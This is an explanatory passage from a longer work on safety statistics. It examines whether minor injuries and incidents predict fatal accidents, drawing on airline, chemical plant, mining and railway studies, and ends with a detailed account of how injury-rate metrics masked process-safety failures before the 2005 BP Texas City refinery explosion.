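All four of Barnett's correlations were negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a lower death risk. If non-fatal events were a good warning, the correlations would have been positive. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise in perfect step, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls in perfect step as the other rises.

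| Non-fatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

An accident in this table involves serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The "serious accidents" category excludes injuries from turbulence and mishaps at the gate. Barnett pointed out that removing these minor events made the indicator worse, when it should have improved it.

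Barnett's four correlations could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that accidents make an airline safer. There were only a few major airlines, and with ten, for example, a correlation usually has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to count as statistically significant. None of the four comes close, and the apparent trend from −0.10 to −0.34 could easily be chance too.

The death risks were also very noisy. From 1987 to 1996, the large national airlines made 44.7 million flights and had only 15 accidents that killed passengers. USAir had by far the worst record, with about five times the death risk of the others. Yet Barnett and Wang calculated that even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11 per cent chance that one of them would have done that badly. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the others'. If most of the difference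 between airlines was luck, no count of minor incidents could have predicted it well.

Uneven reporting is a further problem. An airline whose pilots report every small fault will have more recorded incidents than one whose pilots keep quiet, yet it may well be safer. Uneven reporting matters less for accidents with serious damage, because they are hard to hide, but these accidents produced the most negative correlations.

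Accident and incident rates have also tracked death risk poorly over time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation article, major American airlines reported twice as many accidents and incidents per domestic flight in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, yet passenger death risk fell to a third of its earlier level. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) compared the 20 years from 1987 to 2006 and found a correlation of −0.18 between accidents per departure and death risk. Even for fatal accidents per departure, the correlation was only 0.41, partly because that measure counts an accident that kills one passenger out of 300 the same as one that kills them all.

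Barnett suggests that a non-fatal accident may be a poor warning of deaths because it can also show that a crew is able to prevent them. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and its pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip in Manitoba with only minor injuries on board. The event counts as an accident in the records, but many people found it more reassuring than horrifying because it showed that good pilots could save an aircraft without engine power. A simple count of accidents cannot separate the failure, which could have killed everyone, from the successful recovery. A count limited to one route to disaster, such as near-collisions on runways, might do better.

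### Injuries and accidental releases at chemical plants

Data on American chemical plants come closer to testing the question the oil industry faced after Texas City. _Linking OII and RMP*Info Data_ (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched two sets of federal records for 1,086 facilities from 1996 to 2000: each facility's rate of workplace injuries and illnesses, and its accidental releases of dangerous chemicals, which companies had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency.

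The researchers first separated out the 53 facilities with a serious release, meaning one that killed someone, damaged the environment, did at least $100,000 of damage, or forced people to evacuate or shelter indoors. These facilities had 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, 24 per cent lower than the rate of 3.46 at the others.

The kind of work explains this. Poultry processors had many injuries but few hazardous chemicals, while petrochemical plants had few injuries but large stocks of flammable or toxic chemicals. To account for this difference, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score. For each dangerous chemical, they counted how many times the reporting threshold must be doubled to reach the largest amount on site, then added up the counts. A plant with one chemical at four times the threshold scores two.

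Adjusting for this score removed the negative relationship, but no clear positive one replaced it. Facilities with more than ten injuries a year per 100 workers seemed somewhat more likely to have a release that hurt someone, but the result was not significant (p = 0.14, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about one time in seven). The result for the other serious releases was not significant either (p = 0.091) and showed no consistent trend. Analyzing food processors and chemical manufacturers separately did not reveal a clear relationship either.

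Elliott and colleagues conclude that low injury rates do not indicate a low risk of releases, and they find only marginal support for treating very high injury rates as a warning. This counts more against taking reassurance from low injury rates than against using high ones to predict releases. But only about three of the 1,086 facilities had a release that killed anyone, while 95 had one that injured someone, so even this study is mostly about injuries, evacuations and property damage. It also compares injuries and releases over the same five years and doesn't test whether the injuries came first.

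### How much of an injury rate is luck

Companies often compare recordable injury rates from year to year or use them to choose contractors. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) asked in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR* whether the rate is stable enough for these uses. They modeled injuries as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a company expects λ injuries in a period, the probability of exactly N is λᴺe^(−λ)/N!.

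A company with 100 full-time workers, who together work about 200,000 hours a year, might have a true rate of one recordable injury a year. The formula gives it a 37 per cent chance of no injuries in a given year, 37 per cent of one, 18 per cent of two and 6 per cent of three. Its annual count could go from none to two and back without anything changing on its sites.

For the same reason, one year's recorded rate is a poor estimate of the true rate. If the company records one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Larger companies can estimate their rates more precisely, but Hallowell and colleagues calculate that a company would need about 300 million hours, a year's work for 150,000 people, to report a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way.

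The researchers then analysed 15 years of real monthly records from ten construction firms. They fitted a model to each firm's past injuries and used it to predict later ones. The best models succeeded in only 2 to 4 per cent of trials, so the researchers conclude that the recordable injury rate is 96 to 98 per cent random. A firm needed at least 100 months of records before its past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well. The researchers found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

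Hallowell and colleagues' calculations about luck are sound, but their conclusion that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons goes too far. If injury rates over short periods mostly reflect chance, and deaths are much rarer than injuries, a real link between the two would be very hard to detect. Suppose one firm expects 1.5 deaths in 15 years and another, twice as dangerous, expects three. The safer firm would have three or more deaths about 19 per cent of the time, and the more dangerous one would have at most one about 20 per cent of the time. With that much random variation, ten firms are too few to show reliably whether injuries and deaths are linked.

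The paper's total for hours worked also can't be right, since the ten firms would have needed about 100 million full-time workers to reach it. The confidence intervals don't depend on that total, but the result about deaths is hard to assess without the true numbers of hours and deaths.

### The rule of three

A company's true rate of injuries or explosions is still uncertain when it has recorded none. If an event has not happened in n trials, statisticians put the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability per trial at about 3/n.

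The rule follows from the chance of n trials without the event, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the event has probability p in each trial. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that would produce no events at least one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If 1,000 similar plants operate for a year without an explosion, the yearly risk at each is probably below 0.3 per cent. If a single plant operates for ten years without one, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per cent a year. The exact figure is 26 per cent, because the rule is less accurate for small samples. Ten years without an explosion is therefore compatible with an average of one explosion every four years. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year, the industry would need 30,000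 plant-years without an explosion.

American Airlines, for example, made 7.2 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996 without a passenger death, so the upper bound on its risk of a fatal accident was about one in 2.4 million flights. That was higher than the average for all the trunklines, about one in three million, so the ten-year record could not show that American was safer than average. According to the Flight Safety Foundation article, American then had a fatal accident between 1997 and February 2000, while USAir, which had the worst record of the previous decade, had none.

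The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the risk stays the same and that someone would have noticed the event if it had happened. It also applies only to the event being counted. Three million hours without a recordable injury are good evidence that a refinery has a low injury rate, but they put no upper bound on its risk of an explosion.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from workplace size. Raw injury counts predict deaths at mines largely because big mines have more of both. Barnett, Elliott and Hallowell all used rates, which remove most of this effect. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked, their results for ordinary injuries became much closer to the sceptics' results.

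How well minor incidents predict deaths depends on whether they involve the same hazard. Roof falls can crush miners, so it isn't surprising that mines with more roof falls have more deaths, even if the type of mine accounts for part of the association. A cut hand at a poultry plant has nothing to do with a release of flammable gas at a refinery, and when researchers combine data from both kinds of plant, more minor injuries can go with fewer deaths.

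The studies also differ greatly in their power to detect a weak effect. With 27,446 mines, Yorio and Moore could detect a 2 per cent change in the odds of a death. A comparison of a few airlines or ten construction firms could miss an effect many times larger. So the results from airlines and construction do not contradict a modest association in mining, but they show that a single company would struggle to use such an association.

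Under-reporting can bias the results in either direction. Moore and colleagues think that American mines report nearly all deaths and serious injuries but miss some minor ones. If every mine missed the same share, the ranking of mines would hardly change. But suppose one site has 20 injuries and reports them all, while a worse site has 40 and reports 10. The worse site will look twice as safe, and if it also has more deaths, its low injury count will seem to predict them. Yorio and colleagues cite a comparison by Mendeloff and Burns in which American states with low rates of non-fatal injury tended to have high death rates. Differences in reporting could produce this pattern, since a sprain is much easier to leave unreported than a death.

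On present evidence, a high rate of events that could have killed someone is a reasonable ground for sending an inspector. A high rate of ordinary injuries is a weaker reason to send one, and a low injury rate is poor evidence that a plant won't explode. None of these studies examined individual accidents to see whether the minor and fatal ones had the same causes.

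## Whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes

To find out whether minor and fatal accidents have the same causes, researchers have to classify the causes from reports on individual accidents and compare them across levels of severity. Few have done so. Yorio and Moore describe the findings as mixed and cite two studies that seem to contradict each other. In 1998, Saloniemi and Oksanen concluded that fatal accidents in Finland had distinct causes. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf concluded that accidents and near-misses on British railways had largely the same causes.

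### What would count as a test

The common-cause claim is clearest when applied to one type of accident at a time. It holds that each cause should make up about the same share of all the causes whether the event ends as a near-miss, an injury or a death. For example, if inattention makes up 30 per cent of the causes when trains run past a red signal and stop safely, it should also make up about 30 per cent when they run past one and hit another train. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, use a looser version, in which near-misses and harmful events may arise from similar networks of influencing factors.

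The restriction to one type matters because some types of accident are much deadlier than others. At the invented plant with 1,000 slips and five overpressure events a year, slips make up 99.5 per cent of the incidents but only a sixth of the expected deaths. Suppose that every slip comes from a wet floor and every overpressure event from a stuck valve, whether or not anyone dies. The plant's pooled records would show that wet floors cause nearly all the minor incidents but few of the deaths. Minor and fatal accidents would therefore have different causes across the plant as a whole, even though those of the same type have the same cause.

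Real injury records show the same pattern. Heinrich claimed in 1931 that accidents of every severity had the same causes, but the 1980 edition of his book, co-credited to Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos, rejects the idea. Wright quotes figures from that edition, in which handling materials accounted for 25 per cent of temporary disabilities but only 6 per cent of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13 per cent of the deaths and permanent total disabilities and almost none of the lesser injuries. These figures show that electricity is deadlier than handling materials, but not whether a fatal shock and a harmless one have different causes.

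Minor and major injuries can also have similar statistics but different causes. Lozada-Larsen and Laughery compared 408 major and 6,435 minor injuries at Shell's Deer Park site in Texas. Assembling or dismantling equipment preceded 29 per cent of the major injuries and 28 per cent of the minor ones, and operating a valve by hand preceded 10 and 11 per cent. The researchers took this as support for identical causes, but Wright objects that they had compared activities rather than causes. Two people may both get hurt while turning a valve, one because the wrench slipped and the other because nobody had released the pressure in the line.

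### The Finnish and British studies

Saloniemi and Oksanen had no data on causes either. According to Wright, they compared accident and death rates in Finnish manufacturing and construction with employment, hours worked and unemployment. For construction, they also looked at the volume of building under way, and found that the death rate rose after that volume fell. They inferred that fatal accidents arise differently from other accidents, but conceded that their statistics could hardly settle what causes different kinds of accident.

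Wright rejects the inference altogether because it rests on a ratio. This seems slightly too strong. If minor and fatal accidents had all the same causes, and the chance that an accident is fatal stayed constant, their numbers would rise and fall together. When they don't, either the causes differ or accidents have become deadlier, perhaps because more of the remaining work is high above the ground. The Finnish data don't show which explanation is right, so they are weak evidence against the claim that the causes are the same.

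Salminen and colleagues, also in Finland, did look at causes, assigning 14 possible factors to 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal. They found a statistically significant difference between the fatal and non-fatal accidents, but the factors were much alike. Work habits made up 11 per cent of the factors in fatal accidents and 17 per cent in the others, while organizational factors made up 11 per cent in fatal accidents and 7 per cent in the others. None of the other 12 differed by more than three percentage points. Fatal accidents had more factors each, nearly 14 compared with fewer than 12, but that may be because investigators look harder after a death.

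Wright tried to get round that problem in her railway study, of which her 2002 thesis gives the full account. She collected 240 incidents from one train company. Of these, 17 had killed or injured someone, 25 had caused only damage and 198 were near-misses. She assigned them 750 causes from a list of 21, in four groups: technical faults, errors and violations by front-line staff, failings closer to middle management (such as poor training), and failings higher up (such as bad procedures). She compared each cause's share of the total at each level of severity, so that a deeper investigation, which finds more causes of every kind, would not by itself create a difference.

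None of the four groups of causes differed significantly between levels of severity, but three of the 21 individual causes did. One was knowledge-based errors, which people make when they have to reason through a situation that no familiar rule covers.

| Share of all causes | Injury or death | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based errors | 10% | 2% |
| Training | 8% | 1% |
| Procedures | 17% | 7% |
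| The other 18 causes | 65% | 90% |

Wright calls this qualified support for the common-cause claim. Three of the 21 causes were exceptions, but together they made up 35 per cent of the causes of injuries and deaths and only 10 per cent of the causes of near-misses. A manager who studied only the near-misses would have learned rather little about these three causes.

Wright's strict threshold for statistical significance also favours the claim. She made many comparisons, so she set the threshold below the usual 5 per cent to avoid false alarms. But a stricter threshold makes differences harder to detect, and the claim is supported when no difference is found. Her test statistics imply p-values of about 0.044 for technical faults and 0.046 for middle-management failings, so both differences would have been significant at the usual threshold. However, she also treated the 750 causes as independent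 although many came from the same incident, which tends to exaggerate differences.

Uneven investigation is a bigger problem. All 17 accidents with injuries had gone to a formal inquiry, where a panel questioned witnesses. More than half of the near-misses came from drivers' confidential reports, which Wright followed up with an interview. She suspects that managers who run inquiries tend to look for faults in training and procedures, and that drivers often don't notice their own knowledge-based errors. If so, the three differences may not be real. But uneven investigation could just as easily have hidden real differences. Comparing only the 46 formal inquiries would have been fairer, but just 11 of them concerned near-misses, which is too few to show much.

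Two other studies come closer to a proper test. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, compared accidents and near-misses of a single type, trains passing red signals on Dutch railways, and found the same pattern of causes in both. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer, in a study that Wright also reviews, examined 371 errors in blood transfusion. The causes of near-misses and actual events did not differ significantly among errors that had harmed a patient or could have, but they did among errors that were not expected to cause harm. The study used a significance level of one in 1,000, so the lack of a difference among the more serious errors is weak evidence that their causes are the same, while the difference among the harmless ones is stronger evidence that their causes differ.

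### A pyramid for each scenario

The transfusion result fits a proposal by the Delft safety researcher Andrew Hale that near-misses share causes with disasters only if they could have become disasters. In Hale's model, an accident begins with a deviation from normal working, which leads to a loss of control and then to damage unless a barrier or somebody's quick reaction stops it. Each scenario has its own pyramid, with many deviations at the bottom and a few harmful outcomes at the top. The worst possible outcome ranges from a bruise to a disaster, depending on the scenario.

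The handbook on chemical accidents from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has a section titled "What can cause a minor accident can cause a major accident". This is plainly right within one of Hale's scenarios, since the same failing seal can release a cupful of petrol or a tankful, but often not across different scenarios. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident modelling* compares accident research before the 1960s to medicine two centuries ago, when doctors bled patients for many diseases that they could not tell apart.

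Some evidence from chemical plants supports treating different accident scenarios separately. In unpublished work that Wright cites, Hale found that almost all the injuries that led to lost working time at a Dutch chemical plant happened away from the chemical process, while people were walking around the site or using the stairs. Dunlop reports Hale's conclusion that persuading people to hold the handrail won't do much to prevent a chemical disaster. Tinline and a colleague found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and leaks, either within or between chemical companies.

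But Hale's proposal may be true by definition, because, as Wright points out, Hale doesn't specify what makes two sequences similar. If two accidents belong to the same scenario only when they have the same causes, no evidence could show that accidents in the same scenario have different causes. To make the proposal testable, researchers have to sort accidents by something they can identify before they know the causes, such as the moment when somebody lost control of the hazard.

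Bellamy, Manuel and Oh (2014), in *Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009*, sorted 23,030 accidents using 36 bow-tie diagrams. Each diagram shows the release of a hazard in the middle, such as a falling object or contact with a moving machine part. The barriers that could have prevented the release are on the left, and those that could have limited the harm are on the right. For each failed barrier, the researchers recorded whether people had failed to provide, use, maintain or monitor it, and which management failings led to that.

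Over the 12 years, the number of victims fell by about 49 a year, and nine of the 36 hazards accounted for 47 of these. Explosions, fires and falls from scaffolding became less common, but accidents with falling objects, ladders and moving vehicles, which made up more than a fifth of the total, did not. If the decline had a single cause, such as a general improvement in management, serious accidents would have fallen more evenly across hazards. But the amount of work involving each hazard may also have changed, and Bellamy and her colleagues did not know by how much.

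This database contains only accidents that led to death, permanent injury or a hospital stay, about 1 per cent of all Dutch accidents at work, so it can't show whether a bruise and a death have the same causes. In a 2015 paper, Bellamy extended the comparison to major accidents and concluded that smaller accidents can help people prevent larger ones if both involve the same type of hazard, which is close to Hale's position.

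### A dropped hammer and a sprained ankle

Suppose a scaffolder drops a half-kilogram hammer from 20 metres. It takes two seconds to reach the ground, and somebody walking below covers nearly three metres in that time. Whether the hammer kills that person or lands behind them depends on when the scaffolder let go. The drop has the same causes in both cases: a greasy handle, a missing tool lanyard, and a foreman who never asked for one. A lanyard would prevent both outcomes, and investigators can learn as much from the near miss as they would have from the death.

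Even here the causes don't match completely. The hammer may have missed because the site manager had fenced off the ground below, or because the passer-by had stopped to tie a shoelace. A barrier worked in the first case, but in the second none was left and the site was relying on luck. Someone who reads only "dropped tool, no injury" in the record can't tell these near-misses apart.

A sprained ankle on a refinery staircase is more like the sprained wrist at the petrol depot. The worker might have fallen further and broken her neck, so the sprain could be a warning of fatal falls. But a better handrail would not stop a gas leak or keep leaked gas away from a spark.

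The two could still be connected through whatever she slipped on. Oil from a leaking pump, for example, is evidence of a failing seal, which can start a fire. The injury report would class this as a slip, along with slips on rainwater, and the safety department might well respond with non-slip boots. Hale's approach works only if somebody asks where the oil came from.

### Sorting incidents by how bad they could have been

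Many companies now classify incidents by their worst realistic outcome as well as their actual one. An incident has "serious injury and fatality potential" if it could reasonably have killed or permanently disabled someone. The dropped hammer has this potential even if it hits nobody, but paper cuts don't, however common they are.

The idea addresses a frustration that some safety managers had felt for decades. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director of General Motors recalls noticing in the late 1980s that the exposures that led to deaths at the company had nothing to do with its sprains and strains. The director describes Heinrich's triangle as "a huge barrier" at the time to persuading senior managers, who believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would eliminate deaths.

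ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that Mercer ORC HSE Networks, an association of employers, found that about 20 per cent of the injury cases it examined had the potential to be much worse. At that rate, a site with 100 recordable injuries would have 20 with this potential. The site could halve its injury rate by preventing 50 of the other 80 without reducing its workers' risk of death. ISHN also notes that minor injuries across the United States have fallen while serious injuries and deaths have levelled off. This would happen if companies had mostly prevented injuries that lacked this potential, although reported injuries could also have fallen for reasons other than better safety work.

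The weakness is that somebody has to judge what could have happened. Railway staff who reported incidents to the confidential system that Wright used rated a third of them as potentially fatal. She suggests that some staff exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and that others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators then tried their own rating scale, which also proved unreliable. The share of incidents rated as potentially fatal therefore depends partly on who does the rating, and a company's share could fall from 20 to 15 per cent only because its raters changed.

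Calculating the energy involved removes some of the guesswork. An object's energy when it lands is its mass times the height of the fall times the acceleration due to gravity, so the hammer that fell 20 metres landed with about 98 joules. From half a metre, it would have had about 2.5. Two people who know the hammer's mass and the height of the fall will get the same answer, even if they have different opinions of the scaffolder.

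But energy alone can rank incidents wrongly. A 70-kilogram person who trips on level ground releases about 600 joules if their centre of gravity drops by 0.9 metres, six times as much as the hammer. Most such falls end in a bruise, while the hammer concentrates its energy on a small patch of skull. An analyst who allows for this has to use judgement again. Dunlop also mentions that where nearly everything on a site involves high energy, as at a refinery, sorting by energy puts nearly everything in the top category. Hale's answer is to look for processes that combine high energy with barriers that are likely to fail, and [formal precursor scoring] takes this further by estimating how likely the remaining barriers were to hold.

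Sorting incidents by their potential can also discard useful evidence, such as cases where a train driver passes a red signal but the track layout rules out a collision. It would be sensible to judge each incident by what the same failure could have done anywhere it might plausibly recur. That makes the judgement harder, but it keeps the near-misses that share causes with fatal accidents.

### Management failings behind unlike accidents

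A slip and an explosion can both result from managers putting off repairs, so Hale's separation of scenarios may look too neat.

Investigations of disasters repeatedly find organizational and cultural failings. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues reviewed twelve disasters in different high-hazard industries, including a space shuttle accident, an oil refinery accident and the collapse of a pedestrian walkway. The engineering failures had little in common, but the organizational and cultural failings behind them were strikingly similar.

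This is good evidence that major accidents resemble each other, but much weaker evidence that they resemble minor ones, because all twelve cases were disasters. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which also reports similar causes behind accidents in different industries, explicitly excludes falls from ladders and the mishandling of lathes. There is also no comparison with organizations that escaped disaster. If most companies have poor communication and tight budgets, investigators will find both behind almost any accident they study.

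Wright's railway data do include minor events, and they offer evidence both for and against the management argument. Failings at the highest level of the organization together made up 24 per cent of the causes of injuries and deaths and 25 per cent of the causes of near-misses, as the argument predicts. But two of the three causes that differed significantly between the two groups were training and procedures, which managers control. Because managers who run inquiries may look for exactly these causes, the data can't be used to settle whether the argument is right.

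If shared management failings were the main influence on accidents of every kind, badly run plants would have both more injuries and more releases of dangerous chemicals. Elliott and colleagues found at most weak evidence of this among American chemical facilities. Shared failings might still have an effect, but one too small to detect among differences in the work itself, or managers could be careful about one hazard and careless about another. For example, if a company inspected handrails every week but relief valves only every ten years, nobody could detect the management failing behind its explosions by counting ankle injuries.

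How much minor and fatal accidents have in common also depends on how broadly one describes their causes. Almost any two accidents share "poor management", but that description is too vague to act on. A backlog of 400 maintenance jobs is specific enough to act on, and it may well lie behind both a slip and a leak. An investigator who traces a sprained ankle to that backlog has found something relevant to explosions. If the investigation stops at a missing handrail, fitting one will remove the injury from next year's figures but leave the backlog in place.

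## Personal safety and process safety at Texas City

By early 2005, BP had been putting off repairs at its Texas City oil refinery, near Houston, for years, yet the refinery's injury rate was about a third of the industry average. An explosion there on 23 March killed 15 people and injured 180. The accident is probably the best-known reason for distrusting injury rates as a guide to the risk of an explosion. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The Board conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

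Personal safety means protecting individual workers from falls, cuts, strains and similar harm, for example with a safety harness. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires, explosions and other losses of control over hazardous materials or energy, for example with a relief valve at a refinery. The distinction depends on what goes wrong, not on how badly anyone gets hurt, so a gas leak that drifts away harmlessly is a process safety failure, while even a fatal fall from a ladder is a personal safety failure.

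Some accidents are hard to classify as personal or process safety failures. In September 2004 hot water and steam burned three workers at Texas City, two of them fatally, when they opened a pipe joint. BP's managers described that year's fatal accidents mainly as the result of workers tolerating personal risk, though by the site leader's account these three had broken no rules. The Board counted the September accident as a process safety accident, because a valve had leaked and the pipe had no fitting for checking whether it was still under pressure.

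### How the tower overflowed

The explosion started in the isomerization unit, which made high-octane ingredients for petrol. In this unit, a 52-metre distillation tower separated raffinate, a flammable liquid, into lighter and heavier products. Raffinate entered near the middle, and a furnace heated the liquid at the bottom. Light vapour left through a pipe at the top, and heavy liquid flowed out at the base. The start-up instructions called for about two metres of liquid in the tower.

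BP had shut this part of the unit for a month of maintenance. Operators reported that the level transmitter, which measured the liquid at the bottom of the tower, needed repair, but supervisors postponed the work until after the start-up because they were short of time. A pressure control valve failed to respond in two tests, yet a supervisor signed a form stating that all the control valves worked. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because the unit was about to start, then initialled the checks as complete. Nobody carried out the formal safety review that BP required, which would have made managers clear nonessential people from the area.

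The night crew began filling the tower at 2.15 a.m. An alarm went off at 3.09, when the liquid reached 2.3 metres. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres but did not. The operator kept filling until the transmitter read 99 per cent, which should have meant a level of 2.7 metres, but the level was actually 4 metres. Operators commonly overfilled the tower at start-up because they feared that a sudden drop in the level would damage the furnace. The night operator then stopped filling and left before the end of his shift. The next crew received a one-line log entry.

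The day crew resumed at 9.51 and pumped in raffinate at about 20,000 barrels a day, or 132,000 litres an hour. The tower could hold 586,000 litres, and almost nothing flowed out because the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve shut. He had taken an instruction to mean that the tanks for the heavy product were full, while his colleagues thought it was about the light product. A simple calculation would have revealed the danger, but the start-up procedure did not require one, and the control system showed the flows in and out on separate screens. The operator was also running two other units. The one supervisor who knew the unit well left at 10.47 for a family emergency, and BP sent no qualified replacement.

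As the tower filled, the transmitter indicated that the level was falling.

| Time | Actual level | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 20 m | 93% | 2.6 m |
| 11.50 a.m. | 30 m | 88% | 2.6 m |
| 12.42 p.m. | 43 m | 80% | 2.4 m |
| 1.04 p.m. | 48 m | 78% | 2.4 m |

The transmitter measured how strongly the liquid pushed up on a metal body hanging in it. Once the body was submerged, raising the level further did not change the reading, which depended only on the liquid's density. Hot liquid is less dense, so the reading fell as the furnace warmed the tower. In tests after the accident, the submerged transmitter read 100 per cent in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The hot raffinate at the base was about 0.55 times as dense as water, and 0.55 divided by 0.705 is 78 per cent, the reading just before the tower overflowed. The instrument's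 calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower had a different use.

The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false reading looked right to him. The second alarm did not sound, which seemed to confirm the reading. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass on the tower had been too dirty to read for years.

At 12.59 liquid began to flow out of the base, but this made things worse at first. The hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming raffinate. The upper part of the tower heated quickly, its contents expanded and filled with bubbles, and the level kept rising even though the tower now held less material. At 1.14 liquid spilled into the vapour pipe at the top.

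That pipe ran 45 metres down the outside of the tower to three relief valves. A column of raffinate that tall adds about 43 pounds per square inch, so the pressure at the valves jumped from about 21 to about 64. The valves opened at 40 to 42, as they should have, and kept the tower from bursting. But they discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a 34-metre stack open to the air. In six minutes they released about 196,500 litres, and the drum and stack could hold only 86,200. Some of the excess drained into the sewer, and about 28,700 litres shot out of the top of the stack. The drum's high-level alarm did not register until the moment of the explosion.

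The liquid evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud that spread over about 18,600 square metres. A diesel pickup truck was idling less than eight metres from the drum, and witnesses noticed its engine racing as the vapour reached it. The cloud ignited at 1.20, and the truck was probably the source.

All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet (37 metres) from the drum. Twelve of the 20 people in one double-width trailer died. BP had put the trailers there for maintenance work on a neighbouring unit, and nobody in them was involved in the start-up. If the trailers had been elsewhere, the same explosion might have killed no one, just as the explosion at Buncefield nine months later killed no one.

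### The injury rate and the bonuses

In 2004 Texas City had the lowest recordable injury rate in its history. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives no absolute figure, but the rate was a third of the industry average, which is too low to be due to chance at a site this size. If the industry average were one injury per 200,000 hours worked, BP's 1,800 workers at the refinery would have about 18 injuries a year at that rate, and chance alone would produce six or fewer in only about one year in a thousand.

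So either workers were having fewer injuries or they were reporting fewer. Some evidence points to under-reporting. In the refinery's 2005 safety plan, staff listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk, and many employees told consultants they felt blamed when they got hurt. The Board does not estimate how many injuries went unreported.

BP paid people partly according to the recordable injury rate. In the refinery's bonus scheme, cost categories made up 50 per cent of the total and safety 10 per cent. For 2003–04 the injury rate was the scheme's only safety measure. Managers' performance contracts also covered deaths, days away from work and vehicle accidents, but included no measure of process safety.

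Deaths hardly affected the rate. The official American version leaves them out, and BP's version counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches. In a workforce of 1,800, three deaths in a year would raise BP's rate by less than 0.2. If BP had counted only its own employees, even the explosion would have raised the rate by only about 0.8, because all 15 people killed and 52 of the 66 seriously injured were contractors.

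The table compares what people at BP recorded about the two kinds of safety over the three years before the explosion.

| | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An internal study rates performance as excellent | The same study warns of a possible major incident, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years |
| 2003 | Auditors find personal safety strong | The same auditors find the refinery's equipment in poor condition |
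| 2004 | The injury rate is the lowest ever | A furnace pipe bursts and causes a $30 million fire; leaks and other losses of containment reach 607, up from 399 in 2002 |
| March 2005 | The refinery's manager says that safety performance "may be the best ever" | Staff warn in the safety plan that the site will probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months |

The two entries for March 2005 are from the same week, and the explosion came six days after the manager's message. The manager had also seen the bad news, and wrote that he accepted responsibility for it. But BP's executives in London acted on the injury rate. The vice-president for health and safety in refining said that they had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. They also raised the site's bonuses, despite three deaths in 2004. Nobody can know whether an intervention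 would have prevented the explosion, but this is unusually direct evidence that a low injury rate reassured people who had other reasons to worry.

### Releases, deaths and postponed repairs

The blowdown drum had been involved in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. The stack caught fire in two of them. In the other six, flammable vapour formed a cloud at or near ground level and happened not to ignite. The Board mentions no injuries in any of the eight, so the incidents probably did not affect the injury rate.

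One earlier incident was very similar to the 2005 accident. On 12 February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty level transmitter misled the operators, and its relief valves opened into the same drum. Investigators from Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP at the end of 1998, asked for a review of whether the drum was adequate. Nobody signed off the review as complete, and the drum stayed as it was. In July 2000, under BP, the stack was on fire through five 12-hour shifts, and managers did not investigate.

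The Board's report is inconsistent about how many of the eight incidents the companies investigated, giving none, two and three in different places. The appendix that describes each incident lists two as investigated. Several others were recorded only as pollution. In one case, relief valves opened five or six times over four hours, but the log shows a single release lasting two or three minutes.

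In August 2004 a high-level alarm failed on a similar drum in a neighbouring unit, and the drum overflowed, spewing liquid from its stack. The investigators focused on operator error and the alarm. They did not consider whether the drum was too small or whether its stack should have been open to the air.

A flare would have removed most of the danger, because it has a vessel to catch the liquid and a burner for the vapour. Amoco's own standards called for replacing such stacks whenever a unit had a major modification. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, again without a flare. BP's engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

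Money was short throughout the refinery. An internal review in 2002 found that maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, and attributed the plant's poor condition to the cuts. Texas City already spent more on maintenance than similar refineries did, and its spending rose by a third in 2003–04, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. For example, staff found a furnace pipe thinning towards the end of a shutdown but restarted the unit without repairing it, and the pipe burst in March 2004.

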